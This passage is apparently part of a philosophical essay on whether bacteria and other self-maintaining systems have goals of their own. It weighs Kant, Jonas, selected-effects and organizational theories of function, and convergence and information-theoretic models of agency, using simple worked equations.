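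| Switch | Uses mainly the rate rule when metabolites are low and the food rule when they are high | Still dies from some starting conditions | 1st |

The food rule ignores the bacterium's metabolism. A bacterium with few metabolites and plenty of food could recover if it stayed where it was or found even more food, but because the food is above the target, it moves away and starves. No fixed target could prevent such mistakes, because the right amount of food depends on the state of the metabolism. The metabolite rule correctly sends a hungry bacterium toward food, but it doesn't account for how much food has built up. By the time the metabolites reach their target, the bacterium can't get away fast enough.

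The rate rule does better because the metabolites' rate of change depends on both the food and the metabolites. This fits Di Paolo's emphasis on tendencies. However, the rule falls short of adaptivity because it opposes every change, including recovery. When a nearly dead bacterium starts to grow, the rule reduces its food until the growth stops. The bacterium may then stay near the viability boundary indefinitely, where a small fluctuation could kill it. An adaptive system would resist only changes that lead toward the boundary.

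The switch avoids much of this trouble, and in the example runs it brought every bacterium to a safe state in the middle of the viable region. The four rules ranked in a similar order when Egbert placed the bacteria along a gradient of food, where they had to move to change their supply. The exact ranking is not very reliable, though, because the switch has six adjustable parameters and the other rules have two each. For both rules that rely only on metabolism, the best settings found used the strongest response Egbert allowed, so a wider range might have improved these rules. Egbert also says that the order of the first two rules might differ in another model. More generally, a simple rule will sometimes fail if it responds only to the surroundings or only to the level of metabolites.

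The food rule makes it hard to settle on a single definition of adaptive behaviour. A bacterium that follows it will often survive because of how it swims, which is all that the definition in *Defining Agency* requires. But it never detects whether it is approaching its viability boundary, so it lacks adaptivity in Di Paolo's sense. If agency requires only that behaviour contribute to self-maintenance, Adler's *E. coli* is an agent whenever it swims toward something it can digest. But if an agent must respond to its own condition, then on Adler's account the bacterium's swimming would be something like a reflex, and whether it is an agent would depend on how well the later evidence about its metabolism holds up.

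## Does self-maintenance give a system goals of its own?

When we say that a bacterium steers well or badly, we assume that it has something to gain or lose. Maturana and Varela denied that living systems have any purpose, even survival, so anyone who thinks that a bacterium's goals are its own needs an argument. The usual argument starts from the fact that living things can cease to exist:

1. A living system exists only while certain processes go on.
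2. Those processes depend on what the system does.
3. So some of the things it does help to keep it in being, and others do not.
4. So the things it does succeed or fail for the system itself, and not only in the eyes of an observer.

Swimming up a sugar gradient helps keep a bacterium alive, whereas swimming into a poison does not. According to the argument, the bacterium therefore succeeds when it reaches the sugar and fails when it reaches the poison, whether or not anyone is watching. This conclusion adds a standard of success to premises that concern only causes and effects, and most of the dispute is about where that standard comes from.

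### From Kant to Varela

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant called an organism a natural purpose, meaning roughly something that is both cause and effect of itself. A tree turns what it absorbs into its own substance, and its leaves and trunk depend on each other. In a watch, one wheel moves another but does not produce it, and the watch cannot replace a missing part. Brady (2023), in *Kant on the Problem of the Organism*, explains that organisms troubled Kant because prior causes seem unable to explain them, which leaves only purposes. Kant resolved this by tracing our need for purposes to the limits of our understanding. We have to study the tree as if it had a purpose, but we cannot know that it has one.

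Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, added the element of danger. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas contrasted organisms with things like stones, which go on existing simply by staying as they are. An organism has to keep exchanging its matter for new matter. It does not depend on any particular atoms, but it can never do without a supply, so its existence is always at risk. Jonas concluded that an organism is concerned with its own continuation. Jonas also criticized the founders of cybernetics for calling self-guiding machines purposeful, because such a machine *serves* a purpose without *having* one. (Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, draws a similar line between organisms and present AI agents.)

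In *Life after Kant* (2002), Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela combined the ideas of Kant and Jonas. Reversing Varela's earlier view, they argued that purposes are real features of organisms, not something an observer adds. They thought that the theory of autopoiesis gives a scientific description of the circle Kant had noticed, and that Jonas explains why such a circle has a point of view. By producing itself, a system establishes an identity that it can lose, and things around it become good or bad in relation to that identity. The philosopher Evan Thompson gives the example of sugar, which is food only in relation to a bacterium's metabolism.

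Kant's caution is still part of the debate. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* defends the organizational approach but departs from Kant by putting self-organization ahead of design in the notion of a natural purpose. Whether that is enough to show that organisms have purposes, rather than that we only treat them as if they do, depends on the argument above.

### How far the premises hold

The claim that a system exists only while certain processes continue depends on what we count as the system. A dead bacterium may keep its shape for hours, so what has ceased to exist is its organization rather than its matter. But one could similarly say that "the hot bar" ceases to exist when an iron bar's fire goes out, even though the iron remains. If naming a condition were enough to create something that can cease to exist, the same reasoning would imply that norms are everywhere.

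The claim that the processes depend on what the system does rules out this example, since the bar does nothing to keep the fire going. But it also casts doubt on whether some living things have goals. The spores of certain soil bacteria can lie dormant for years with hardly any metabolism, and their existence then depends very little on anything they do. A defender could say that a spore has goals only once it germinates, or that its goals belong to the whole life of the bacterium.

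Whether an action helps a system maintain itself depends on what we compare it with. Swimming to a weak source of sugar helps a bacterium compared with staying put, but not compared with swimming to a richer source nearby. The period matters too, because food that prevents starvation today may damage the heart over thirty years. Once the alternative and the period are fixed, whether the action helps is a matter of fact. The organism's own mechanisms arguably fix some of this, since they determine what else it could have done.

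All three of these claims seem true of a candle flame, since its own heat keeps it burning. A flame can also put itself out, by melting so much wax that the wick drowns or by using up the oxygen in a closed jar. If the argument is valid, a flame that drowns its wick has failed by its own standard.

### The circle and the flame

Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, use the flame against the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that grew out of autopoiesis and includes Varela and Thompson. But they first object that the loop between sensing and moving is a circle, without the beginning, end or direction that an arrow has. A bacterium's movement affects what it senses, which in turn affects how it moves. An observer can describe the process as starting with either, and nothing in the process favours one description over the other. Villalobos and Ward conclude that no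 part of the loop is the target of the rest. We pick out the environment as the target because we happen to be in it.

Villalobos and Ward then consider the reply that organisms respond to some features of their surroundings and not others. They point out that a flame does this too. It needs oxygen or some other oxidizing gas and is unaffected by argon, but nobody thinks that it seeks or values oxygen. Similarly, hot water takes up material from tea leaves but not from the tea bag. Villalobos and Ward allow that a circular organization and selective responses might together give a system direction, even though neither does alone, but they say enactive theorists would then need to explain why the combination works.

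The argument about the circle is the weaker of the two. It depends on every part of the loop being equivalent, but the parts are not equally precarious. If we separate a bacterium from its sugar, the bacterium falls apart and the sugar stays as it was. Only the bacterium has a mechanism that modulates the exchange. So the loop has an asymmetry that does not depend on the observer's point of view.

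The flame is a harder case because its relation to its wax is asymmetric in the same way. Autonomy theorists can answer that a flame lacks adaptivity, which Villalobos and Ward explicitly do not discuss. When the wick is about to drown, the flame does not detect this and respond by burning lower. Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno gave a related answer in a 2009 paper on biological functions. They require a self-maintaining system to produce several distinct parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways, and a flame has no such parts.

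These answers distinguish the flame from the bacterium, but Villalobos and Ward ask why that difference should give rise to norms. The reason may be that one part of a bacterium can fail while the rest carries on, which can't happen in a flame. A bacterium with a jammed motor is still a bacterium, and the rest of it keeps building and supplying the motor even though the motor no longer gets it to food.

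We still need a reason to measure the motor by survival rather than by some other effect. Bacteria also turn sugar into heat, and do so more reliably than they survive, so why not call heat production their goal? The autonomy theorists' best answer is that survival helps to explain why the motor is there. The motor brings the bacterium to food, which fuels the processes that maintain the motor. The heat disperses into the water, and its absence would not harm the motor. Similarly, the heart's pumping helps to maintain the body that maintains the heart, but the sound of its beating does not.

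This defence seems to support the modest conclusion that a bacterium's own organization can single out a standard no observer had to choose, and that its motor can fall short of that standard. It does not show that falling short *matters* to the bacterium. Jonas thinks it does, because we are living things ourselves and know from the inside what it is to be concerned about our existence. But our concern may come from having brains rather than from being alive. Weber and Varela's talk of a point of view goes beyond what the argument supports.

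The modest conclusion may be enough for a theory of agency. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran and colleagues asked only for a norm by which an interaction can succeed or fail. But the line between the flame and the bacterium is less sharp than they would probably like, because a flame's heat also helps keep it burning. According to *Beyond Control* (2026), some members of the enactive school see purpose as the core of the approach, while others see it as a pre-scientific crutch that the mathematics of dynamical systems will eventually replace.

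### Goals from natural selection

The main rival account, the selected-effects theory, bases functions and goals on evolutionary history. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed it in the 1980s and 1990s. On this theory, a trait's function is whatever effect led natural selection to favour it. Hearts have the function of pumping because animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants. A bacterium has the goal of reaching sugar because its ancestors reproduced more when they swam toward sugar. This goal does not depend on an observer either, but it comes from the bacterium's ancestry, not from its self-maintenance.

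The organizational account of Mossio, Saborido and Moreno gives a trait a function if it contributes to maintaining the system's organization and that organization produces and maintains the trait. For most familiar traits, the two theories agree. They come apart in less ordinary cases:

| Case | Selected effects | Organizational account |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy heart | Its function is to pump | Its function is to pump |
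| A new mutation gives one bacterium a pump that expels an antibiotic | No function yet | The pump has a function as soon as it helps to keep the bacterium alive |
| A heart too damaged to pump | It still has the function of pumping, and fails at it | Unclear, because it no longer contributes |
| Sperm | Their function is to fertilize eggs | A function only if the organization includes more than the father |
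| A self-maintaining cell that chemists build from scratch | No functions from selection | Its parts have functions |

The first bacterium with the new pump survives a dose of antibiotic that kills its neighbours. A selected-effects theorist can agree that the pump is useful to the bacterium but say that it has no function until selection has acted on it. This position is consistent, though it leaves open how many generations have to pass. The organizational account has the opposite problem, because it counts too many effects as functions. If some scar tissue happens to press a leaking blood vessel shut, the body maintains the scar and the scar helps to maintain the body, so on this account closing the vessel is the scar's function.

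The case of the damaged heart supports the selected-effects account of function. If a trait has a function only while it performs it, the trait can never malfunction, so the function cannot serve as a norm, which must be possible to violate. Defenders of the organizational account can point out that the rest of the body still supplies the heart and can work only if the heart pumps. This reply is plausible for a heart that has just stopped, but it becomes less plausible as the rest of the body breaks down too.

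The built cell matters most for agency. Suppose it swims toward food, repairs itself and retreats from poison exactly as a natural bacterium does. According to the selected-effects theory, the cell has no goals of its own until it has had descendants and selection has acted on them. It seems strange that two cells could be alike in every present respect, yet only one be trying to reach the food. A selected-effects theorist may reply that this seems strange only because everything we have ever seen behave this way had ancestors.

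*Function and Selection Beyond Externalism* (Rama, 2025) reviews a different challenge to the theory. Developmental biologists have disputed the usual evolutionary view that natural selection is the only force that adapts organisms to their surroundings.

### Traits that serve the next generation

Reproduction is the hardest case for the view that an organism's goals come from self-maintenance. Sperm do nothing to keep a male alive, and producing them uses up resources. Some animals, such as Pacific salmon, die soon after they breed. If an organism's only goal is its own continued existence, reproduction is at best irrelevant to that goal and often works against it.

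Saborido, Mossio and Moreno responded in 2011 by extending the system to include both parent and offspring, which they argued realize the same self-maintaining organization at different times. On this view, sperm help maintain the organization, which then produces more sperm, so they have a function in the same sense that a heart does.

Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez objected in 2016 that this gives up what was distinctive about the account. A sperm that fertilizes an egg helps produce a new organism, which will later make *other* sperm, but it does not cause its own continued existence. So the organizational account can explain why a male has sperm only by citing what earlier sperm did. That is an etiological explanation, one that explains a function by how the trait came to be there. The best-known etiological theory is the selected-effects theory. Artiga and Martínez conclude that the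 organizational account is just another etiological theory, with no real advantage over the standard ones.

Mossio and Saborido replied in the same year that Artiga and Martínez had misunderstood closure. They accept that the account is etiological but deny that it is backward-looking. They say that closure is a pattern of mutual dependence that can be described without regard to time, and that the system in question is not the lineage of ancestors and descendants. On their view, a trait has a function because of its place in the pattern, and the pattern explains why something occupies that place in any generation.

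The reply still distinguishes the organizational account from the selected-effects account. Selection requires competing variants and a pattern of mutual dependence does not, so the new antibiotic pump can still have a function in the first bacterium that has it. But the reply creates a problem for the argument from precariousness, which was about an individual that can cease to exist. When a salmon dies after breeding, the pattern it shares with its offspring carries on. If the pattern sets the standard, the salmon has succeeded, but it is no longer clear that it has succeeded *for itself*. The organizational account can therefore explain the function of sperm or derive an agent's goals from the agent's own existence, but I doubt that a single notion of self-maintenance can do both.

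Woodford compares evolutionary accounts of purpose with those of the neo-Aristotelian philosophers Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot, which rely on the pattern of an organism's life cycle. By their standard, an oak that never makes acorns would presumably fall short because making acorns is part of how oaks live, whether or not it helps that oak survive. This accounts for reproduction easily, but the standard comes from the kind of organism, not from the individual's efforts to survive.

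### Does the goal make a difference?

Even if a bacterium has a goal, the goal may not affect what the bacterium does. In *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami borrow an example in which Sid climbs a hill because he wants to, but a complex process in his brain also triggers the climbing. If that process is enough to produce the climb, Sid's wanting seems to play no part in causing it. They argue that theories that identify goals with constraints face the same difficulty, because if the constraints fully account for how the behaviour is organized, the goal is superfluous.

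They therefore propose the Participation Criterion, which requires that it be possible in principle to distinguish by measurement between behaviour that is directed at an end and behaviour that is not. They add that physiology must not already completely explain the measured difference.

One theory Froese and colleagues test against this criterion is Rod Swenson's. Swenson holds that systems tend to organize themselves in whatever way uses up the available energy fastest, and that this explains the origin of life. They object that the theory does not distinguish a living thing from a convection cell in a heated liquid, and point out that an organism that always used up its energy as fast as possible would soon die.

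Closure only partly meets the demand for a measurable difference. The simplified bacterium in the glass chamber loses its closure, yet everything inside may keep working as before. An experimenter could detect the change only by removing the glass or otherwise testing what depends on what. Sensitivity to need is easier to measure. The simulated bacteria of Egbert and colleagues left a food once it became indigestible, whereas bacteria that steered only by surface receptors would have stayed.

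But the chemistry of the simulated metabolism fully explains that difference, so the difference does not meet the additional demand. As far as I can see, only a gap in the physical explanation could meet it. Froese and colleagues accept this and say that no fully deterministic organism could meet their criterion. They suggest that when meaning affects behaviour, it shows up as extra unpredictability in the body's processes. They call this suggestion speculative, and it would also be hard to confirm, because a body has many sources of noise and researchers would have to show that this particular noise came from a goal.

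The additional demand seems too strict. The physiology of heart muscle fully explains each beat, but we don't conclude that the heart's function is an illusion. Similarly, a bacterium's need for sugar consists in the state of its metabolism, which affects how it swims. The need is not a second cause that competes with the bacterium's chemistry. Froese and colleagues would regard this view as one step away from eliminating goals altogether. They are right that it leaves no role for a goal *over and above* the mechanism, but the modest kind of norm that self-maintenance can support doesn't require one.

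Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* sets a more reasonable standard, which is that a scientific account of agency should locate it among natural causes and show that our explanations cannot do without it. Closure does well on the first requirement. It also helps explain why a mechanism stays in working order, which an account of how the mechanism operates does not. It is more doubtful that biologists need the notion of a goal to explain this, and some evolutionary biologists are sure that they don't.

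### Svensson's criticism

In *Why agency and natural purpose should be kept out of evolutionary biology*, the evolutionary biologist Erik Svensson (2026) argues that what people perceive as agency and natural purpose is only a historical product of natural selection, a case he makes at length in the journal *Philosophy, Theory, and Practice in Biology*. He allows that the two concepts can be useful as metaphors and can guide research, but he thinks they add little to our understanding of evolution and encourage biologists to think of it in human terms. They could also encourage naive adaptationism, the assumption that every trait is there because it is useful. Svensson traces the concepts to Aristotle, Kant and the German Romantics, and associates them with ideas that biologists have since discredited, such as vitalism. He says biologists can reject agency and natural purpose without having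 to explain everything by genes.

In a later post, *Agency in evolutionary biology* (2026), Svensson applies this to how animals look for food and water and keep their bodies in a steady state, the behaviour that autonomy theorists care about most. He sees no reason why past selection could not explain all of it.

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) had already made a similar case in *Biological agency*, and one of their objections applies directly to self-maintenance. They say a goal can explain something only if we can detect it other than by looking at what the behaviour achieves. Otherwise we infer the goal from the outcome and then use it to explain the outcome. They doubt that anyone can avoid this circularity without appealing to natural selection. The organizational account does at least offer a way to detect goals independently, because a biologist can find out what a bacterium's parts depend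 on, and so what would keep it going, before watching where it swims.

The science writer Philip Ball defends agency against this critique in *A response to 'Biological agency'*. He agrees that goals come from evolution and that agency has mechanisms, but denies that either fact makes agency redundant. Evolution also produced vision, and we still need optics and neuroscience to explain it. Knowing that foxes are adapted to chase hares does not tell us whether a particular fox will chase one, which depends on how hungry it is, whether it has young to look after and how dangerous the chase looks. A theory of agency would describe how organisms combine such considerations. Ball is right that explaining where a capacity came from does not explain how it works, but he goes too far in saying that adaptation as such predicts nothing. Behavioural ecologists have used it to predict, for example, how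 long an animal should feed in one place before moving on.

The theory Ball has in mind does not exist yet. In a 2023 report for the Templeton Foundation, which funds much of the research on this subject, he wrote that biologists lack widely accepted models of agency. He says much the same in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), where the philosopher Samir Okasha suggests that "agency" is often just a fancy word for plasticity, an organism's ability to respond differently in different conditions. The biologist Sonia Sultan answers that her notion of agency involves neither conscious desire nor anything beyond physical processes, and that one can test whether organisms have it.

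Some defenders claim much more than Ball does. Corning (2026), in *Teleonomy and synergy*, calls Darwin's theory seriously deficient because it failed to acknowledge that the purposiveness of organisms shapes evolution. Svensson's criticism is most effective against such claims about what drives evolutionary change. A self-maintenance theorist can accept nearly everything he says about evolution, because the self-maintenance theory is about what makes a goal belong to a particular organism now. Selection may well explain why bacteria swim toward sugar, but it could not explain why the chemists' newly built cell did so, and we would still want to know whether that cell was trying to reach the sugar.

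## Can self-maintenance be described as convergence to a target?

If an organism succeeds by staying alive, then being alive seems to be a target like any other. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby held a similar view. Nave (2022) explains in *Every body’s gotta eat* that Ashby took survival to be only stability under disturbance. On this view, an organism differs from a pendulum only in having more complicated ways of regaining stability.

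We can restate Ashby's idea in terms of optimizing systems. If the target configuration set contains every state in which a bacterium is alive, the bacterium seems to be an optimizing system with that target, because it recovers from many disturbances. Self-maintenance would then be one kind of convergence, and the self-maintenance criterion would be the convergence criterion with a restriction on which targets count. Someone who favours convergence could reasonably ask why we should restrict the targets at all, since a thermostat converges to its target temperature just as a bacterium converges to its target of survival.

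A model with a single variable is enough to show what this reduction captures and what it leaves out.

### A structure that makes itself

Let *x* be the amount of some structure that helps to produce more of itself, such as the enzymes and membrane of a very simple cell. It changes according to

d*x*/d*t* = *a*·*x*²/(1 + *x*²) − *x*.

The first term is production. It rises steeply at first, because the parts have to work together, and then levels off at *a*, which stands for the supply of food. The second term is decay. With *a* = 2.5, the two terms compare as follows:

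| Amount of structure (*x*) | Production | Decay | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.40 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3.00 | −0.75 |

Apart from *x* = 0, production equals decay only where *x*² − *ax* + 1 = 0, which gives

*x* = (*a* ± √(*a*² − 4))/2.

For *a* = 2.5, the solutions are 0.5 and 2. The structure settles at 2 if it starts above 0.5 and decays toward 0 if it starts below. If it starts at exactly 0.5 it stays there, but even a slight disturbance sends it toward 2 or 0.

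The model has two attractors, life and death, and death is in some respects the more robust. Small deviations shrink at a rate of 0.6 per unit of time near the living state at 2, and at a rate of 1 near death at 0. Death also remains an attractor at any food supply *a*, while the living state disappears if *a* falls below 2. We therefore need some reason other than convergence for saying that the cell isn't trying to die.

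A defender of the convergence criterion could require the target set to be small, which would exclude death by decay but not death by freezing. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million. A bacterium that dies and falls apart drifts into so large a set that it is hardly converging. But a bacterium that freezes to death ends up in a much smaller set of arrangements than it occupied while alive, and so does any other bacterium in the same cold. Bacteria therefore reach a small target reliably when they freeze, even though being frozen is not their goal.

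The important difference seems to be that a structure is doing the producing at 2 but not at 0. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, make the related point, which they trace to Kant, that a system's norms come from whatever makes its existence possible. This is a plausible reason to treat life rather than death as the goal, but it concerns what produces what, and we could not have inferred it from the positions of the attractors.

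### Running out of food

Below *a* = 2 there is no living state to return to, and the structure decays from any starting value, but the cell does not die immediately. Suppose it has settled at *x* = 2 and then drifts into a place where *a* is only 1.5. It takes about 4.7 units of time for *x* to fall to 0.5. If the cell gets back to *a* = 2.5 before then, it will recover. If it gets back later, it will die even though food is plentiful. With *a* = 1.9 it would have about 15 units of time, and with *a* = 1 only 2.6. Its survival therefore depends on restoring the food supply in time, which is the kind of regulation that adaptivity requires.

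Barandiaran and Egbert studied a similar model, in which a single quantity stands for all the chemicals in a metabolism that makes more of itself. When they held the food level at 1.4, the metabolism settled at 7.57 if it started above about 1.76, and at 0 if it started below. There was no living state below a food level of about 1.1. They mapped every combination of food and metabolism and, as in Egbert's comparison of steering rules, divided the map into a viable region and a precarious one, where the cell will die unless the food changes. They also identified a terminal region, where the cell is still alive but no change it could undergo would save it in time.

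The terminal region exists because food cannot increase without limit. A membrane, for instance, limits how much can enter at a time. In the small model, a cell that could raise *a* to 10 would recover from any value above about 0.1. If it can raise *a* only to 2.5, it cannot recover from values below 0.5.

For each point in the precarious region, Barandiaran and Egbert then calculate the smallest steady increase in food that would bring the cell back to the viable region before it is too late. They call the result the normative field, and count behaviour as following the cell's norms if its effects correlate positively with the field. In another paper, Barandiaran uses the field to distinguish three kinds of failure. A trait that pushes the cell in the right direction but too slowly is subfunctional, one that doesn't push it in the right direction is malfunctional, and one that has no effect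 is nonfunctional. For example, a cell has a subfunctional motor if it needs 6 units of time to swim out of a place but has only 4.7 units to get out. If the motor carried the cell away from the food, the motor would be malfunctional.

As with the glider, no modeller has to choose the limits of survival. The field also allows for failures short of death. But its arrows measure how far the cell is from *life*. We could use the same equations to calculate the smallest reduction in food that would kill each healthy cell, and draw arrows pointing the other way. The chemistry determines the lengths of both sets of arrows, so to say that only one set represents the cell's norms, Barandiaran and Egbert still need their argument about what makes the cell possible.

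### Is being alive a small enough target?

An optimizing system has to start from a larger set of configurations than it ends in, which is why a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle isn't one. The reduction has trouble meeting this requirement. With *a* fixed at 2.5, the cell survives if *x* is above 0.5 and dies if it is below. If the target set is "all the states from which the cell survives", a surviving cell starts in the target set and stays there, and nothing outside the set ever enters it, so the target is as large as the basin.

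We could choose a narrower target, such as values of *x* close to 2, and the cell does converge on those from 1 or from 3. But then the target is no longer survival, because a cell that hovered at 1.2 for the rest of its life would miss the target and still maintain itself. Maturana and Varela also required an organism to keep its organization, but did not require it to return to any particular state.

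A better answer is to let the food vary. If the target is the viable region, the basin can also include precarious states, provided the cell acts to leave them. Suppose it can swim from a place where *a* is 1.5 to one where *a* is 2.5 in 3 units of time. Starting from *x* = 2, it arrives before *x* falls to 0.5. Starting from *x* = 1, it has only about 2.3 units before that happens, so it arrives too late. The basin now extends beyond the target, and its edge depends on how fast the cell can swim.

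Convergence therefore describes an organism that acts to stay alive much better than one that merely stays alive. This partly supports the reduction as an account of agency, since Di Paolo argued that self-production alone is not enough for agency. But it doesn't show that self-production is itself convergence to a target.

### The thermostat and its hardware

An idealized thermostat obeys an even simpler equation:

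d*T*/d*t* = −*c*(*T* − 20).

The temperature *T* returns to 20 degrees from any starting value. If *c* is 0.5 per hour, a room at 12 degrees warms to about 17 in two hours. The system has only one attractor and no threshold below which recovery fails, so if robust convergence were the only criterion, the thermostat would meet it better than the cell.

Whoever set the thermostat chose the target of 20 degrees. The constant *c* stands for the heater, the wiring and the walls. Nothing in the equation makes or repairs them; it assumes they are always there, so the thermostat can't break down in it. If a real heater burns out, bringing the room back to 20 degrees with a portable stove won't repair it. In the cell's equation, production depends on *x* itself, so there is a threshold below which the cell has too little structure to replace what decays.

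However, we cannot tell from even a complete description of how *x* changes whether a system produces itself. An engineer could build an electronic circuit whose voltage followed the cell's equation exactly, settling at 2 volts from any start above 0.5 and falling to 0 from any start below. The circuit would have the same attractors and basins as the cell, but it would not produce its own chips, which would come from a factory and still be there when the voltage was zero.

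One could reply that we have left out most of the circuit. Flint insists on describing the whole physical configuration, and if we include the chips among the variables, the two systems behave differently, because a cell recovers from losing some of its enzymes but the circuit doesn't recover from losing a chip. Perhaps a self-maintaining system is one whose target set includes the good condition of its own machinery.

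This is the best version of the reduction, but it counts too many systems as self-maintaining. A robot, a technician and a well-stocked workshop also make up a system that returns to a state with a working robot in it. To explain why the cell repairs *itself* and the robot doesn't, we have to know which parts produce which others, which is what closure of constraints describes. An experimenter can find this out by removing parts one at a time and seeing what stops being renewed. The results are facts about the system's dynamics, though not about its attractors and basins, so self-maintenance needn't involve anything beyond dynamics.

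Nave's example of the control centre of Britain's electricity grid shows why a loop isn't enough either. The centre matches supply to demand to keep the voltage at 400 kilovolts, and it runs on electricity itself. If it failed for long enough, its backup generators would run down and it would stop, so it depends at least weakly on its own success. But its transistors and copper wires would survive the blackout, and it could resume work when the power came back. A cell's activity maintains its parts as well as its power supply, so Nave concludes that a cell depends on its activity to exist, while the control centre depends on its activity only to keep operating.

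### When the variables themselves change

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed set of variables, but over longer periods living things acquire new ones. A caterpillar has no wings, so the condition of its wings isn't part of its state, but a few weeks later their condition may decide whether it survives. When a mutation gives a bacterium a pump that expels an antibiotic, the state of the pump becomes a variable that none of its ancestors had. Some theoretical biologists, including Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil, argue that nobody could list such variables in advance, and that biology therefore can't use fixed state spaces as physics does. Nave argues similarly against any attempt to define an organism by fixed equations.

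If this is right, we can't write down the set of states in which a lineage is alive, because it includes creatures that don't exist yet. If we described everything by the positions of atoms, the same variables would apply to every creature, and the living arrangements would form a definite set even if nobody could list them. That seems correct, so in principle self-maintenance can still be described as convergence to a target. But in practice we would learn which arrangements belonged to the target only by seeing what survived, so the claim that life converges on being alive would predict very little. The problem is much smaller for a single bacterium over an hour than for a species over a million years.

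In *A heterogenetic theory of living systems*, Sarti and Citti (2026) try to provide mathematics for systems that maintain themselves and have a history. They begin with a field, such as the concentration of a chemical at every point in a dish. The edge of a cell is wherever the field crosses a chosen threshold, so the chemistry determines where the edge is. The field changes by one rule inside the edge and another outside. Chemicals react and spread along an ordinary time *t*, and the rules themselves can change along a second time, τ.

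Self-maintenance appears in this framework as a fixed point. If 𝒜 stands for the action of the rules on a field φ, the condition is

𝒜(φ) = φ.

Applying the rules to the field gives the same field, so the edge stays where it is. If the rules change slowly, the fixed point changes too, and the cell passes through a series of different self-maintaining states. Reproduction is a cycle that ends with two copies of the original cell. If the rules change during the cycle, it doesn't quite close, and the offspring differ from the parent. Old rules stay in the repertoire the offspring inherit and can become active again later.

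Sarti and Citti tested this on a standard model of two reacting chemicals, in which spots of high concentration, or cells, grow and divide. When diffusion followed the same rule everywhere, a single round cell multiplied until its descendants filled the space. A different diffusion rule inside the cells made them and their descendants hexagonal. In other runs, the rule changed partway through, and round cells became square and produced square descendants. In the last simulation, each division could give one daughter a new rule, which produced a mixed population of round, hexagonal, square and elliptical cells.

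These cells inherit something like a history, but the simulations don't yet contain the kind of novelty that Longo and Montévil have in mind. The programmers chose the new rules from a short list and switched them in. A rule chosen from a known list is just one more variable, with one possible value for each rule on the list. The cells also consist of the same two chemicals throughout, so the chemical variables stay the same while the laws change. Sarti and Citti leave the system open to events that their equations don't determine, and they think this is where novelty can enter. They have confirmed only by simulation that cells with different rules inside and outside can maintain themselves and reproduce, and they describe the differences between the rules used so far as very weak.

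Sarti and Citti's definition of closure expresses self-maintenance as a steady state, 𝒜(φ) = φ. A dish with no cell in it also satisfies this condition, since an even mixture of fresh chemicals does not change. Sarti and Citti present the condition as a form of Montévil and Mossio's closure, but that closure requires a set of constraints that produce one another, which is much more than a single edge that persists.

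### Information that a system needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert connect the two criteria differently, by asking what information a system needs in order to last. A rock in a field and a bird that has hidden food in a forest may both still exist in a year, but the bird will survive only if it remembers correctly where it hid the food.

Their method compares a group of systems with an imaginary group in which the match between each system and its surroundings is scrambled. They choose a system, an environment and a length of time. They measure the system's viability at the end of that time as its negative entropy, which is high if the system is very likely to be in one of a small number of states. Then they calculate what the viability would have been after scrambling. The difference between the two viabilities is the value of the information.

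If we swap rocks between fields, they crumble no faster over the next year, so the information has almost no value for them. Hurricanes last about as well over the next hour if we move them to another stretch of warm ocean. But if we move the birds to other forests, they can't find their food, and many more of them die. The value can also be negative, as it would be for a mutant bacterium that detected food and swam away from it, so a system can fail by this measure.

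In an example from Kolchinsky and Wolpert, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five locations, one of which contains food. It knows which one, and this takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of information. It moves toward the food and can eat from one location away. If it doesn't eat in time, it enters a disordered "death" state from which it has practically no chance of returning. The agent can reach food in any of the middle three locations from where it starts, so telling these apart makes no difference to its survival. It needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. That takes about 1.37 bits, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the semantic information. They suggest that something is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information.

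The measure separates the bacterium from the thermostat in roughly the way that autonomy theorists want. Suppose we cross the wires in a block of flats so that each thermostat responds to the temperature of a different flat. The thermostats will last as long as before, so the information has no value for them, as it had none for the rocks. But this result depends on what we count as part of the system. If we include the room's temperature, crossing the wires makes that temperature drift, so the information does have value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose choosing the boundary and the length of time that give the largest values, which would at least take the choice away from the observer.

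They acknowledge that the scientist, not the system, supplies the viability function. They defend this by saying that negative entropy applies to every physical system and that nearly any goal requires continuing to exist. They also hope to derive viability from the system's attractors eventually. This will probably be hard, since even the small model has one attractor for life and one for death. Low entropy is also only a rough proxy for survival. They point out that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so a human who turned into a rhinoceros would still score well.

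Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure also doesn't require a system to produce anything. A delivery robot with a good map avoids falling down the stairs, but falls if the map is scrambled. By this test the map has semantic information for the robot, although the robot has never made or repaired any part of itself. The measure gives a precise account of using information to avoid destruction, but it leaves out the rebuilding that an organism also does.

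### The free energy principle

The British neuroscientist Karl Friston has made a much more ambitious attempt to describe living things in terms of the states they tend to occupy. His free energy principle began as a theory of the brain, and he later extended it to all life and beyond. Nave quotes his summary of what it implies for organisms: "avoid surprises and you will last longer".

Surprise here means surprisal, the negative logarithm of a state's probability. If a kind of bacterium spends 90% of its time at one level of acidity and 0.1% at another, its surprisal is about 0.15 bits at the first level and about 10 bits at the second. A system's average surprisal over time is its entropy, so a system that keeps its surprisal low stays within a small range of states.

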